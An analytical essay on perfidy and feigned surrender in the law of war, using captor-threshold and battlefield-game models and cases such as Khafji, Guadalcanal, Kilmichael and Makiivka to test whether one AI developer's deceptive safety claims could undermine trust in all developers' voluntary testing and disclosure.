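# Feigned surrender and deceptive safety claims: whether one AI developer's deception damages the checks that all developers share

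## What perfidy is and why one act is said to harm everyone

Perfidy, in the law of war, means inviting an enemy to trust that the law protects someone, with the intent to betray that trust. The usual example is a fake surrender. In January 1991, during the Persian Gulf War, Iraqi forces entered the Saudi town of Ras al-Khafji and fought the Coalition, the alliance formed to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. Iraqi soldiers waved a white flag and laid down their weapons. When a Saudi patrol came forward to accept the surrender, other Iraqis fired on it from buildings on both sides of the street. Elsewhere in the battle, an Iraqi officer walked towards Coalition troops with his hands up, and once he was close, he drew a pistol from his boot and fired. He was killed in the fighting that followed. The US Department of Defense's *Report to Congress on the Conduct of the Persian Gulf War* (1992) describes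 both incidents, and the *Digest of United States Practice in International Law* (2005) reprints its account.

The patrol gave up its cover only because the law obliges soldiers to accept a surrender. Iraq lost too, because when the Coalition's ground offensive began some weeks later, other Iraqi soldiers who really wanted to surrender had to approach an enemy that, according to the US Department of Defense, Khafji had made more cautious. The Department concluded that no Iraqi violation of the law of war brought a military advantage, with the possible exception of the Scud missile attacks, which forced the Coalition to put considerable effort into hunting the launchers.

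A similar worry arises about companies that build advanced AI. Much of what outsiders know about the dangers of AI models comes from the companies' own statements and from tests they weren't legally required to allow. If one company deceives others about its safety work, outsiders may stop believing the honest companies too. Whether that worry is sound depends partly on how the argument about surrender works and how good the evidence for it is.

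### What the law forbids

The standard definition of perfidy comes from Article 37 of *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Perfidy is an act that invites an adversary's confidence that the law of armed conflict entitles him to protection, or obliges him to give it, with the intent to betray that confidence. The treaty's examples are feigning surrender or a wish to negotiate under a flag of truce, feigning wounds or sickness, feigning civilian status, and feigning protected status by using the signs or uniforms of the United Nations or a neutral state.

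Because perfidy must abuse a legal protection, it excludes much that most people would call treacherous, such as fighting in the enemy's uniform. *The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Land Warfare* (US Army and Marine Corps, 2019) explains that this disguise abuses no protection, because the law does not generally protect enemy soldiers from attack. A separate rule forbids it anyway. Intent matters just as much. The handbook counts playing dead as perfidy if a soldier does it to draw the enemy close enough to shoot, but not if he does it to survive.

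Article 37 bans killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy, not perfidy itself. A fake surrender that leads to no death, injury or capture therefore falls outside the article, although Article 38 forbids deliberate misuse of the flag of truce. States also disagree about capture. The United States is not a party to the Protocol and is bound instead by customary law, the unwritten rules that arise from states' general practice. According to *Perfidy and ruses of war* in the International Cyber Law: Interactive Toolkit, the United States holds that the customary ban does not cover capture, while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the Geneva Conventions, holds that it does. On either view, the ban does not cover destroying property by perfidy.

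Some lawyers think a ban that depends on results is too weak. Geoffrey Corn (2023), in *The Case for Attempted Perfidy*, argues that the law should treat the attempt as unlawful, which would put more weight on the treacherous conduct and less on whether anyone was hurt. His proposal fits the idea that perfidy harms people beyond its immediate victims, since troops can learn to distrust a white flag as easily from an ambush that misses as from one that kills.

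Most deception in war is legal. Legal deceptions are called ruses, and the treaty lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples. An army that pretends to retreat so that its enemy will chase it into an ambush is using a ruse. If it pretends to surrender to draw the enemy into the same ambush, it commits perfidy, even if the same number of people die. An enemy fooled by the false surrender relied on a sign that the law required it to honour, whereas one fooled by the false retreat relied on its own reading of the battlefield, which it knew the other side would try to distort. The US Army and Marine Corps similarly justify allowing the use of an enemy's passwords on the grounds that armies expect each other to try it and take precautions.

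A borderline case arose at Khafji, where Iraqi tanks entered the town with their turrets reversed and swung their guns forward only as the fighting started. This may have confused coalition ground troops, who were on the defensive and had orders to fire only on a clear sign of hostility. Some of the press speculated that the manoeuvre was perfidy, but the Department of Defense disagreed, saying that a reversed turret is not in itself a recognised sign of surrender.

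A fake surrender is so effective because of the rule on quarter, which requires soldiers to spare the lives of enemies who surrender. Article 40 of the Protocol forbids ordering that there be no survivors, threatening an enemy with this, or fighting on that basis. Article 41 forbids attacks on a person who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, so long as he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. Under Article 44, even soldiers who have broken the law of war generally keep their right to be prisoners of war once captured, with a narrow exception for some fighters who fail to carry their arms openly.

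The duty has limits in practice. According to the US Army and Marine Corps, a white flag signals only a wish to communicate, and the other side need not cease fire merely because it sees one. Those who raise the flag must make their intentions clear. The law also does not define exactly when a surrender takes effect. *United States, Surrendering in the Persian Gulf War*, the ICRC's reprint of part of the Department of Defense's Gulf War report, calls this a gap and treats the matter as one of reasonableness: one side must offer to surrender, and the other must be in a position to receive the offer and act on it. Captors therefore have to judge, often within seconds and under fire, whether the people in front of them are really surrendering.

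### Why one act is said to harm everyone

The belief that perfidy is worse than other deception is much older than the Protocol. Richard Jackson, in *Perfidy in Non-International Armed Conflicts*, quotes the Dutch jurist Cornelius van Bynkershoek, who thought every kind of deceit lawful in war except perfidy, because enemies who have made a promise stop being enemies as far as that promise goes. Jackson also finds the same distinction in the Lieber Code, the rules that the Union army adopted in 1863 during the American Civil War. The Code accepted deception as a necessary part of war but rejected perfidy. The same article ruled out any hostile act that makes the return to peace unnecessarily difficult, a harm that extends beyond the immediate victim.

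A modern US Army and Marine Corps handbook lists three things that breaches of good faith put at risk. The first is the safety of protected people, such as civilians and soldiers who have stopped fighting, because an army finds it hard to respect their protection once it suspects that its enemy is abusing such claims. The second is the dealings that enemies need to have during a war, such as arranging surrenders or collecting the dead and wounded. The third is peace, since nobody can negotiate a ceasefire without some trust, and a war without ceasefires ends only when one side has annihilated the other. The handbook adds that commanders may find it harder to make their troops obey the law after enemy treachery has killed some of them.

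This is a prediction about what would probably happen, so it is hedged. Breaches "may" undermine protections and "may" put people at greater risk. The law professor Sean Watts goes further in *Law-of-War Perfidy* (2014), writing that even one instance of perfidy "can permanently compromise the possibility of humanitarian exchange between belligerents." If that is right, soldiers might refuse to accept surrenders for the rest of a war after the first fake one.

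Watts asserts this in the opening passage of his article without offering data. He does note that early military codes prescribed summary death for treacherous correspondence with the enemy, that medieval custom sanctioned blood feuds to avenge knights killed by treachery, and that Thomas Jefferson listed English perfidy among the grievances in the Declaration of Independence. These examples are good evidence that people hate betrayal and punish it severely, but weak evidence that one betrayal ends humane dealings for good. Testing that would require looking at what happened to surrendering soldiers afterwards. And because the claim is only that one betrayal "can" have this effect, a single war in which trust never recovered would make it true without showing how often this happens.

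Watts also argues in the article that states have narrowed the ban too far. In his view, treaties turned a principle that any soldier could understand into a technical formula better suited to lawyers and tribunals, and the formula no longer does enough to protect good faith between enemies. This argument does not depend on the claim that the damage is permanent, because a broader ban could still be worth having if each act of perfidy does moderate damage that fades with time.

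American military rules are in tension with the idea that one abuse is decisive. The US Army and Marine Corps agree that abuse of a flag of truce endangers its future recognition and may justify rejecting later flags. But they say isolated abuses generally do not permit troops to reject later flags without an express order from a competent authority, which for these two services would normally be the theatre commander. The decision therefore belongs to a senior officer who can ask whether the abuse was a policy or the work of a few men, rather than to the soldiers who have just been shot at. Frightened troops may not follow the rule, however.

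Events after Khafji give the stronger claim little support. The Department of Defense found no sign of a centrally directed Iraqi policy of perfidy, and judged that the few incidents had no major effect on how the Coalition planned or carried out operations. Coalition forces kept accepting surrenders during the ground offensive, and the US 1st Infantry Division took hundreds of prisoners by nightfall on the day it broke through the Iraqi defensive line.

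There are reasons to be cautious about this evidence. The Department was defending its own side's conduct, including the division's controversial use of ploughs to fill in trenches that Iraqi soldiers were still defending. A count of prisoners also leaves out anyone who tried to surrender and died because a wary soldier did not believe him. The ICRC raises a related doubt in the questions it attaches to the text, asking whether there could have been even more prisoners. Still, if one abuse were usually enough to destroy the practice of surrender, two in a single battle should have done more visible damage.

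### The argument applied to AI developers

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. These companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for (help with making biological weapons, for example) and what they will do if they find them. They usually publish test results when they release a major model, and they sometimes let an outside evaluator, a body separate from the developer, test the model or review the company's claims. Laws in some places now require parts of this, but much of it still depends on voluntary arrangements, meaning testing, auditing or disclosure that developers have agreed to without a legal duty. Governments use the results to decide whether to regulate, business customers use them to choose a model, and rival developers use them to judge how cautious they can be without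 falling behind. Members of the public mostly have to trust what others tell them about the results.

The argument that one developer's deception harms all of them can then be put in four premises and a conclusion:

1. Restraint rests on belief that the sign is genuine. Soldiers hold their fire at a white flag because they believe that the people under it have stopped fighting.
2. One exposed abuse lowers that belief about everyone who uses the sign, including people who had nothing to do with the abuse.
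3. Others then withdraw their restraint, and people who use the sign honestly lose its protection.
4. Safety statements support AI testing and disclosure in the same way that signs of surrender support quarter.

Therefore, a developer that deceives others about safety harms every developer that makes such statements honestly, along with everyone who relies on them.

Premise 2 is about exposed abuse, because a deception that nobody discovers may be very dangerous but does not lower anyone's trust. The premise is also vague about who "everyone" is. After Khafji, "everyone" could have meant the other soldiers in that Iraqi unit, the whole Iraqi army, or any soldier in any later war who raises a white flag. The reported caution concerned Iraqi forces, so it fits the first two readings but is not evidence for the third. For AI the widest reading matters most, because the developers are separate,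 competing companies with no common commander.

One of premises 2 and 3 can also be true without the other. Coalition troops seem to have trusted Iraqi surrenders less after Khafji but kept accepting them, perhaps because the law and their orders required it. Suspicion of AI developers could likewise spread widely while governments and evaluators carried on much as before. The whole comparison depends on premise 4, the premise on which the law of war is least informative. Soldiers raise a white flag so that the enemy will hold fire. A developer that publishes a safety report wants something less definite from its readers, such as leaving a test voluntary or accepting a result they have not reproduced, and they usually have more than a few seconds to decide.

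## How a false surrender changes what captors do

### The captor's threshold

A soldier who sees a white flag can make two mistakes. He can accept a surrender that turns out to be an ambush, or he can shoot people who really meant to give up. Let L be the loss from the first mistake, c the cost of the second, and p the chance that the surrender is genuine. If he accepts, his expected loss is (1 − p)L, because he loses L only when the surrender is false. If he refuses, his expected loss is pc. He does better to accept when (1 − p)L is smaller than pc, which is the same as

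p > L / (L + c).

If L is 9 and c is 1, the captor should accept a surrender when the chance that it is genuine is above 90%. If L and c are equal, he should accept when that chance is above 50%. Premise 1, that restraint rests on belief that the sign is genuine, therefore holds in this simple case, but how sure a captor must be depends on what he would lose by accepting a fake surrender or refusing a real one.

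*Niall Ferguson's Political Economy Approach to Prisoner Taking and Prisoner Killing* (Dollery and Parsons, 2007) reviews a 2004 article in which the historian Ferguson called this choice the "captor's dilemma". Prisoners can provide information and labour, serve as hostages, and encourage their comrades to surrender by example. A captor who refuses a real surrender loses these benefits and may also stiffen the enemy's resistance. But the enemy may be bluffing, and even genuine prisoners need guards to take them to the rear, which is often dangerous and leaves fewer men at the front. The loss c is the benefits of taking prisoners minus the trouble of guarding them.

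The army and the nation gain from prisoners, while the soldier and his immediate comrades run the risks, as Edele observes in *The Red Army and German POWs*, a study of the Eastern Front in the Second World War. Suppose a soldier feels only a tenth of the harm of refusing a real surrender, so his c is 0.1 instead of 1. His threshold rises to 9/9.1, or about 99%, and he refuses surrenders that his army would want him to accept, even when only 2% are fake. An army can narrow this gap by punishing soldiers who deny quarter or rewarding those who grant it. Ferguson, in *You don't win wars just by killing people*, mentions that American troops in the Pacific were offered extra leave and ice cream for taking Japanese prisoners alive.

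### How far one fake moves an estimate

According to premise 2, one exposed abuse of a sign lowers belief in everyone who uses it. Any captor who learns from experience will become somewhat more suspicious after a false surrender, but it is harder to say how much.

Imagine two captors who both expect 2% of surrenders to be fake and who both tolerate up to 10%. The first is as sure of his estimate as if he had seen 100 surrenders, two of them fake. After one more fake, his estimate rises to 3 in 101, or about 3%, and he goes on accepting surrenders. The second is only as sure as if he had seen 10 surrenders, which at 2% comes to 0.2 of a fake, a fraction that represents a guess based on little evidence. After one fake, his estimate rises to 1.2 in 11, or about 11%, so he stops accepting them. The first captor would stop only after nine fakes in a row.

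Long experience helps less when the margin is small. If L were 39 instead of 9, a captor would tolerate only 2.5% fakes. Even the first captor would stop accepting surrenders after a single fake, because his estimate would rise from 2% to 3%. One fake therefore matters a lot only when captors have little experience or were already close to refusing.

The second captor may also struggle to trust surrenders again. Two genuine surrenders would lower his estimate to about 9%, but a soldier who shoots at white flags doesn't find out which were genuine. His estimate stays at 11% unless he hears from units that still take prisoners or his officers order him to take prisoners again. The permanent damage that Sean Watts describes could come about this way, but only if the captor has little experience and no other source of information. Soldiers usually have other sources.

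Uncertainty about what happened weakens the effect of an apparent fake. If the second captor thinks there is a 50% chance that the incident was deliberate, he should add only half a fake to his count. His estimate then rises to about 6%, and he keeps accepting surrenders. The calculations above also treat all surrendering enemies as one group. If the captor blames only the unit that faked its surrender, his estimate for everyone else stays the same.

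### The battlefield game

So far, the captor has been estimating a fixed rate of fake surrenders. In a real war, each side's conduct also depends on what it expects from the other. The political scientist James Morrow models both sides together in *Modeling Minutia* (2009), a draft chapter for a book on the laws of war. In his model, soldiers from two large armies meet in random pairs, and each chooses whether to honour or violate the law without knowing what the other will do.

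A soldier who violates the law against an enemy who honours it gains T, the temptation, but pays a personal cost t for doing so. This cost differs between soldiers and is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so some have few scruples and others have many. A soldier who honours the law against a violator gets V, his vulnerability, which is a negative number. The soldier's own payoffs are:

| | Enemy honours | Enemy violates |
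|---|---|---|
| Soldier honours | 0 | V |
| Soldier violates | T − t | −1 |

The armies are so large that no soldier expects to meet the same opponent twice, so he has no reason to fear later retaliation. His choice depends on his own scruples and on the share of enemy soldiers he expects to violate, which we can call q. Honouring gives him qV on average, and violating gives him (1 − q)(T − t) − q. He does better to honour the law if

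t > [T − q(T + V + 1)] / (1 − q).

Because t is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the number on the right is also the share of soldiers who violate. In an equilibrium, both armies' expectations come true, so nobody has a reason to change what he does.

Let T be 0.1 and V be −1.4, values chosen here for illustration. If soldiers expect 20% of the enemy to violate the law, the formula gives 0.16/0.8, so 20% of them violate it too. If they expect 50%, it gives 0.25/0.5, so 50% violate it. If they expect every enemy to violate it, each soldier gets −1.4 by honouring the law and −1 by violating it, so they all violate it. Violation rates of 20%, 50% and 100% are therefore all equilibria for the same soldiers facing the same temptations, and which one they reach depends on what they expect the enemy to do.

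Most violations in the worse equilibria come from fear. Only soldiers with a personal cost below 0.1, a tenth of each army, would want to violate the law against an enemy who was sure to honour it. They make up half of the violators when the violation rate is 20%, a fifth when it is 50% and a tenth when it is 100%. The rest would prefer that both sides honoured the law, but violate it because they fear being the only ones to honour it. They also end up worse off, since a soldier who honours the law loses 0.28 on average when 20% of the enemy violate it, whereas everyone loses 1 when restraint breaks down completely.

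If V falls slightly, to −1.5, the 20% and 50% equilibria both disappear and only total breakdown remains. As vulnerability worsens, the lowest self-sustaining violation rate rises to about 32%, then jumps to 100% at a V of about −1.47. So restraint could collapse because betrayal had become somewhat more deadly, even if the soldiers were no more inclined to betray each other than before.

When V is better than −1, however, a soldier who is certain that his enemy will violate the law still does better to honour it, so total breakdown cannot sustain itself. Morrow suggests that chemical weapons may be such a case, since a soldier might prefer a small risk of being gassed to a battlefield where both sides use gas regularly. He expects soldiers to be more vulnerable in the treatment of prisoners and the wounded, where their own lives are more directly at stake. Premise 3, that others withdraw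 their restraint, is therefore more plausible where someone who is alone in keeping the rules suffers more than he would if everyone broke them.

The game covers violations in general, such as shooting prisoners or looting houses as well as faking a surrender, so the 20% is not a rate of false surrenders. Morrow discusses perfidy in words in the companion chapter, which is included in IILJ's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* (2009), a set of seminar papers from New York University. Like the US Army and Marine Corps, he expects perfidy to erode respect for protected people, and he adds that soldiers who feel at risk from it may break the law to protect themselves. The same fear drives most of the violations in the game, but the game doesn't measure how much of that fear one false surrender would cause. Morrow later tested his wider theory against the wars of the twentieth century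 in *Order within Anarchy* (2014).

### A tipping point

The 2009 model is static, so it identifies patterns of behaviour that could last but not how an army moves from one to another. The companion chapter in the IILJ papers notes that soldiers learn how the enemy acts, but does not model that learning. A simple way to fill this gap is to assume that in each round of fighting, soldiers expect the violation rate they saw in the previous round. This assumption is not part of Morrow's model, but it gives the 50% equilibrium a clear meaning.

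With T at 0.1 and V at −1.4, if a rumour leads both armies to expect a violation rate of 40%, about 37% of soldiers violate, which is fewer than expected. In the next round 33% violate, then 30%, and the rate drifts back towards 20%. If the rumour had led them to expect 60%, 70% would have violated, and everyone would have in the next round. The tipping point is 50%, a rate that would persist until a small disturbance sent it down towards restraint or up towards breakdown.

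This resembles a threshold model in social science, in which each person decides whether to join a riot or strike based on how many others have already joined. Lehmann and Zhukov's study of why soldiers surrender, *Until the Bitter End?* (2017), traces the idea to Mark Granovetter's 1978 work.

One false surrender will usually not be enough to push soldiers' estimate from 20% to the tipping point. If that estimate carries the weight of 10 past cases, one more violation raises it to 27%, and the rate falls back. If it carries the weight of only one past case, the violation raises it to 60%, and restraint collapses. The story would also have to reach most of the army, since a few frightened soldiers cannot move the average very far. An ambush that the whole army hears about on the first day of a war is therefore more dangerous than the same ambush after a year of orderly surrenders.

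The margin can also be much narrower. At a V of −1.46, the lower equilibrium is about 27% and the tipping point about 37%. If soldiers' estimate rested on the equivalent of five past cases, a single violation would be enough to push it past the tipping point.

Once restraint has broken down, removing the original cause does not restore it, because soldiers need to expect a violation rate below 50% before they start to hold back again. Restoring restraint also takes stricter discipline. Morrow models discipline separately, as a government that chooses how likely it is to catch soldiers who break the law, with a punishment of −1 for each one caught. If the enemy honours the law and T is 0.1, a 10% chance of being caught is enough to deter everybody. When this model is combined with the battlefield game, a soldier who honours the law alone after a breakdown loses an extra 0.4, so the government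 would have to catch more than 40% of violators before he would do so.

### When enemies stop surrendering

When captors refuse surrenders, they also give the enemy a reason to keep fighting. Ferguson argues that this prolonged the Second World War on the Eastern Front and in the Pacific. German and Japanese soldiers fought on long after they could hope to win, he says, partly because surrender had become too dangerous when opposing armies killed prisoners to protect themselves or out of hatred.

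Dollery and Parsons think he applies the idea too widely. They point out that German soldiers surrendered in large numbers to the western Allies, despite harsh punishments and constant propaganda from their own side. In the Pacific, determined American efforts to persuade Japanese soldiers to surrender had little success until the Emperor announced Japan's defeat on the radio. The Japanese may still have expected to be killed, but their own army's contempt for soldiers who surrendered could also explain this. Dollery and Parsons conclude that the argument applies in full only to the Eastern Front.

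Lehmann and Zhukov offer broader evidence from 597 battles fought between 1939 and 2011. A state's ratification of the Geneva Conventions, which might lead enemy soldiers to expect good treatment, had no clear effect by itself on how many surrendered to it. Soldiers were more likely to surrender when others had recently done so. In a simulation of an average summer battle for the Soviet army in the Second World War, raising the number of its soldiers recently taken prisoner from zero to 300,000 increased the expected number surrendering from about 69,000 to about 297,000.

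Surrender spread in this way only where the opponent had ratified the Conventions. In the roughly 30% of cases where it had not, earlier surrenders had no discernible effect on later ones. The study presents this result as tentative. Ratification is also only a rough guide to how soldiers treat prisoners, and the study did not measure how often captors refused surrenders. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if soldiers follow their comrades into captivity only when they think they will survive it.

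A captor who frightens honest soldiers out of surrendering can make his suspicions more justified. Suppose that out of 100 white flags, 98 are genuine and two are fake. If 80 of the honest soldiers fight on instead, 20 flags remain, including the same two fakes. The share of fakes has risen from 2% to 10%, the most that the captor in the first example could tolerate.

Two things work against this spiral. Soldiers have less reason to fake a surrender once captors stop trusting white flags. Refusing a surrender also does more harm when the enemy then fights to the death. If c rises from 1 to 3 while L stays at 9, the captor can tolerate up to 25% fakes instead of 10%. He may not act on this if the extra harm falls mainly on the rest of his army, which is why the leave and ice cream could make a difference.

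### What the models leave out

In the battlefield game, both soldiers face the same choice at the same time. Dollery and Parsons point out that in a surrender, one side decides whether to fight on or give up, and the other decides whether to kill or capture. The two sides may swap roles in the next battle, and what they do today can change what each could gain or lose later. Dollery and Parsons think a realistic model would need to include all of this.

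They also stress repeated contact, which the battlefield game rules out by assuming that the same soldiers never meet twice. During the First World War, the same battalions often faced each other across the trenches for long periods. They could respond in kind to restraint or violence, and some passed on their informal truces to the units that replaced them. American troops moving from island to island in the Pacific had little chance to form such habits. Repeated contact can also make things worse, because units remember past killings as well as past restraint.

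None of the calculations explain where soldiers' first expectations come from. According to Edele, official propaganda on both sides of the Eastern Front predicted enemy atrocities before there was any evidence of them. The fighting there was merciless from the first day, whereas in the Pacific it became so over time. Soldiers who start a war expecting the worst may already be past the tipping point, in which case restraint breaks down even without a false surrender.

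Soldiers may also kill prisoners for reasons other than their own safety. Edele lists revenge, weak discipline and perceived military necessity among the causes of prisoner killing by the Red Army. A soldier who shoots a prisoner to avenge a friend may know that the surrender is genuine, so better evidence that white flags can be trusted would not stop him.

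## What the record of war shows about false surrenders

Killings that follow a false surrender are weak evidence by themselves, because soldiers also kill prisoners for other reasons. A case supports premises 2 and 3 only if the false surrender happened, it made soldiers suspicious of people who had no part in it, and that suspicion is why they refused later surrenders. Even the best-known cases rarely show all three.

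### The Goettge patrol and the war in the Pacific

In August 1942, a few days after US Marines landed on the Pacific island of Guadalcanal, they captured a Japanese naval warrant officer who told them that some of his comrades to the west might be willing to surrender. A Marine patrol then reported seeing a white flag in the same area. Lieutenant Colonel Frank Goettge, the division's intelligence officer, believed that starving Japanese were wandering the jungle and that the Marines should help them surrender. He took charge of a planned reconnaissance patrol and added a surgeon and a Japanese linguist. The 25 men landed after dark on 12 August. Japanese troops opened fire as they moved inland, and only three men, who had been sent back to report, survived.

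If the account in Zimmerman's *The Guadalcanal Campaign*, an official Marine Corps history, is right, nobody offered the patrol a surrender, false or genuine, although people often tell this story as an example of Japanese treachery. Zimmerman saw no reason to doubt the prisoner, who volunteered nothing and agreed only after a lot of questioning that a surrender was possible. The white flag was probably an ordinary Japanese battle flag, and the Marines were too far away to see its red centre. Goettge's changes delayed the patrol by almost twelve hours, and in the dark it landed by mistake on a beach he had been specifically warned to avoid because strong Japanese positions overlooked it. Zimmerman adds that prisoners' information was so reliable throughout the campaign that it amazed the Marines, and that no document records a prisoner trying to deceive them.

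The episode could still have made Marines distrust white flags, because those who believed the story had as much reason for suspicion as if it were true. Researchers who study cooperation use "noise" to mean uncertainty about whether an apparent violation was deliberate, was accidental or never happened, and it can spread distrust even when nobody has cheated.

American troops became reluctant to take Japanese prisoners. In *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of Morrow's *Order within Anarchy*, Chilton notes that the Allies were willing to take prisoners in Europe but less willing in the Pacific, although they had ratified the same treaties for both. Veterans and historians have blamed Japanese soldiers who faked surrender or injury, and there are enough such reports that false surrenders probably played some part. But several other explanations also fit the contrast.

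One is that few Japanese soldiers tried to surrender. The Japanese army's Field Service Code of 1941 told them not to bear the shame of being taken alive, and if they obeyed, the Americans would have taken few prisoners however much they trusted white flags. It is hard to tell whether the Japanese did not try to surrender or the Americans refused to let them. On Guadalcanal a week after Goettge's landing, for example, a Marine patrol surprised 34 Japanese who were laying communication wire and killed 31 of them, while the other three escaped. Zimmerman does not mention anyone trying to surrender, so we cannot tell from this fight whether the Marines would have accepted.

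Racial hatred could also explain the difference between the two theatres, even if there had been no false surrenders. American wartime propaganda often portrayed the Japanese as apes or vermin, and soldiers who thought of them that way may have had fewer scruples about killing prisoners. But dehumanising language doesn't always stop armies from taking prisoners. Some British soldiers in the First World War also called Germans vermin, and their army still captured about 500,000 Germans.

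The Japanese treatment of prisoners gave Americans another motive for refusing quarter. Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, describes how Japanese officers beheaded captured American airmen under a 1942 law that made air raids on Japan punishable by death or at least ten years in prison. A Japanese colonel, one of 25 officers later convicted of murder, testified that the law was meant to deter further raids and to frighten American mothers into starting an anti-war movement. An American who refused quarter because of such killings might have believed that the surrender in front of him was genuine.

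These explanations probably reinforced each other, and nobody can say how much of the reluctance came from false surrenders alone. The offers of leave and ice cream for live prisoners suggest that American commanders, at least, thought their men could accept more surrenders than they did. The Pacific war is therefore reasonable evidence that many reported false surrenders can contribute to a lasting refusal to accept surrenders when the fighting is already brutal, but it is poor evidence that a single one can, especially if the most famous example was a misunderstanding.

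### Kilmichael and the false surrender as an excuse

On 28 November 1920, during the Irish War of Independence, an Irish Republican Army (IRA) column under Tom Barry ambushed a patrol of Auxiliaries at Kilmichael in west Cork. The Auxiliaries were a paramilitary police force of former British officers. The ambush killed sixteen of the Auxiliaries and three of Barry's men. In his 1949 memoir, Barry wrote that some of the Auxiliaries shouted that they surrendered, and that when his men stood up, other Auxiliaries shot them. When the Auxiliaries shouted again that they surrendered, Barry told his men to keep firing, and they did so until all the Auxiliaries were dead.

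If this is true, Kilmichael is a clear example of premises 2 and 3, because one false surrender led a commander to refuse another within minutes, from men who may not have taken part in the first. But in 1998 the historian Peter Hart accused Barry of inventing the false surrender to justify killing the survivors.

The story is older than the memoir. In The Irish Times' *New evidence challenges claim Tom Barry invented story of false surrender*, the historian Barry Keane cites a letter that the Irish Army's Southern Command wrote in June 1924 to support a pension claim by the father of one of the dead IRA men. According to the letter, the son had stood up to accept a surrender and been shot through the head. Tom Barry had fought against that army in the Irish Civil War, so he is unlikely to have influenced the letter. Keane also cites a journal article from 1921 and the 1932 autobiography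 of a former commander of the Auxiliaries. These sources are strong evidence that Tom Barry did not make up the story in 1949, but weaker evidence that it is true, since someone who wanted to excuse the killings could have started it soon after the ambush.

Other veterans' accounts give Barry less support. In The Irish Times' *Kilmichael* (2022), the historian Eve Morrison recalls reading all 1,773 witness statements in the Bureau of Military History, an archive of testimony from the independence struggle, and finding that those about the ambush did not fit his version. In *Kilmichael* (2023), a review of Morrison's later book, O'Callaghan thinks she makes a strong case that a false surrender, if there was one, probably did not cause the IRA deaths. He is less convinced when she treats veterans' silence about a fatal false surrender as contradicting Barry, and he notes that some veterans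 backed Barry fully. Morrison and O'Callaghan both accept that nobody can now establish exactly what happened.

Both sides accused each other of treachery from the start. Morrison's *Kilmichael* describes overstated press releases in which Dublin Castle, the seat of the British administration, alleged that IRA men in British uniforms had tricked the Auxiliaries and massacred the wounded. Others replied that the Auxiliaries had died because they faked a surrender. This claim helped the IRA whether or not it was true, because it presented the killing of helpless men as a response to a trick.

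The IRA did not always need a false surrender as an excuse for killing men who had surrendered. O'Callaghan mentions the ambush at Dromkeen in Limerick, where veterans almost all said that the IRA had executed opponents who had surrendered, and where local people celebrated the killings. So we cannot infer that Barry lied merely because the story suited him. Dromkeen also shows that fighters may kill opponents who surrender even when nobody has faked a surrender or invented a story about one.

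Premise 2 therefore needs to cover alleged abuses as well as exposed ones. If captors kill prisoners and then claim that the surrender was fake, comrades who believe them become more suspicious of the next white flag. Enemy soldiers who hear about the killings become less willing to surrender, so the spiral of distrust can start even if nobody faked a surrender. An army can reduce false surrenders by disciplining its own troops, but it cannot stop the enemy from falsely alleging them.

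The accusation also makes actual false surrenders harder to deal with. Once people know that killers use claims of false surrender as an excuse, they have reason to doubt a captor who truthfully reports one. A court or commander then needs evidence from someone other than the captors, and at Kilmichael there was very little because almost all the Auxiliaries were dead.

### Makiivka

In November 2022, as Ukrainian forces recaptured Makiivka in the Luhansk region, a Ukrainian soldier filmed Russian soldiers coming out of an outbuilding one at a time and lying face down in a yard. Ten were on the ground when another man came out and opened fire on the Ukrainians. One of the Ukrainians raised his rifle towards the gunman, and the video ends. Later drone footage shows 12 bodies in Russian uniforms. Most of the men who had surrendered were still lying where they had been before the shooting, and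 some seemed to be bleeding from the head or upper body. VOA's *Russian Accounts of Deadly Surrender Incident Omit a Key Fact* describes these events, drawing on a New York Times investigation.

The footage is better evidence than anything from Guadalcanal or Kilmichael, but it does not show whether the prisoners died in crossfire or the Ukrainians shot them after the danger had passed. The Moscow Times' *Visual Investigation Details Captive Russian Troops’ Deaths By Shooting* (2022) reported that experts disagreed about whether the killings were a war crime or self-defence.

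Each government accused the other. Russia's lower house of parliament condemned the murder of unarmed prisoners without mentioning the gunman. Ukrainian prosecutors opened a case against the Russians for feigning surrender, and according to the Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group, the regional prosecutor classified the incident as perfidy.

That classification depends on what the Russians intended. If they had planned the attack together, the surrender was perfidious. If the gunman acted alone, the other ten may have surrendered in good faith and died because of a decision they knew nothing about. He came out shooting, so he may not have faked a surrender himself, unless he was deliberately using theirs as cover. The footage does not establish what they intended, and the people who could have explained it were probably all killed.

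The United Nations human rights office judged the videos highly likely to be authentic and called for a forensic investigation. Four months later, the United Nations' *Treatment of Prisoners of War and Persons Hors de Combat* (2023) concluded only that killing the men who had surrendered would be a war crime "if deliberate". It did not find that the gunman had committed perfidy. By then, Ukrainian prosecutors had opened investigations into five episodes of alleged mistreatment of prisoners, involving 22 victims, but none had reached court.

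Makiivka shows how an attack during a surrender can endanger everyone surrendering at that moment. It is much weaker evidence about premise 2, because captors who shoot during an attack may be just as willing as before to accept other surrenders. To test the premise, we would need to know whether Ukrainian units that heard about Makiivka became less willing to accept surrenders.

### What comparisons between states can show

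Political scientists have compared many wars to find wider patterns. Morrow's dataset covers wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1899 to the Gulf War of 1991. It splits each war into pairs of opponents, such as the United States and Japan in the Second World War, and rates each side's compliance with the laws of war on nine issues, including the treatment of prisoners and the protection of civilians.

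The data support the idea that restraint is partly reciprocal. Morrow (2007), in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, found that reciprocity was stronger when both opponents had ratified the relevant treaty. Democracies that had ratified a treaty were more likely to comply with it, but ratification made no difference to how non-democracies behaved. Compliance was lower on issues where individuals had more scope to break the rules. Accepting a surrender is an example, because a single frightened or angry soldier can refuse one.

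Chilton reports a similar result from Morrow's 2014 book. When both sides had ratified a treaty, they were more likely to hold back, but if one side violated it, the other was also more likely to violate it. This is the best statistical support for premise 3, since it suggests that a shared rule can lead states to answer a violation in kind.

In the Second World War, about 4% of the prisoners Germany took from the Western powers died in its camps, while 57% of its Soviet prisoners died, more than three million people. Morrow's theory attributes this gap to the relevant treaties, which Germany and the Western powers had ratified and the Soviet Union had not. But the Nazi government also regarded Soviet peoples as racially inferior and planned a war of annihilation against them, so the lack of ratification can't be the whole explanation.

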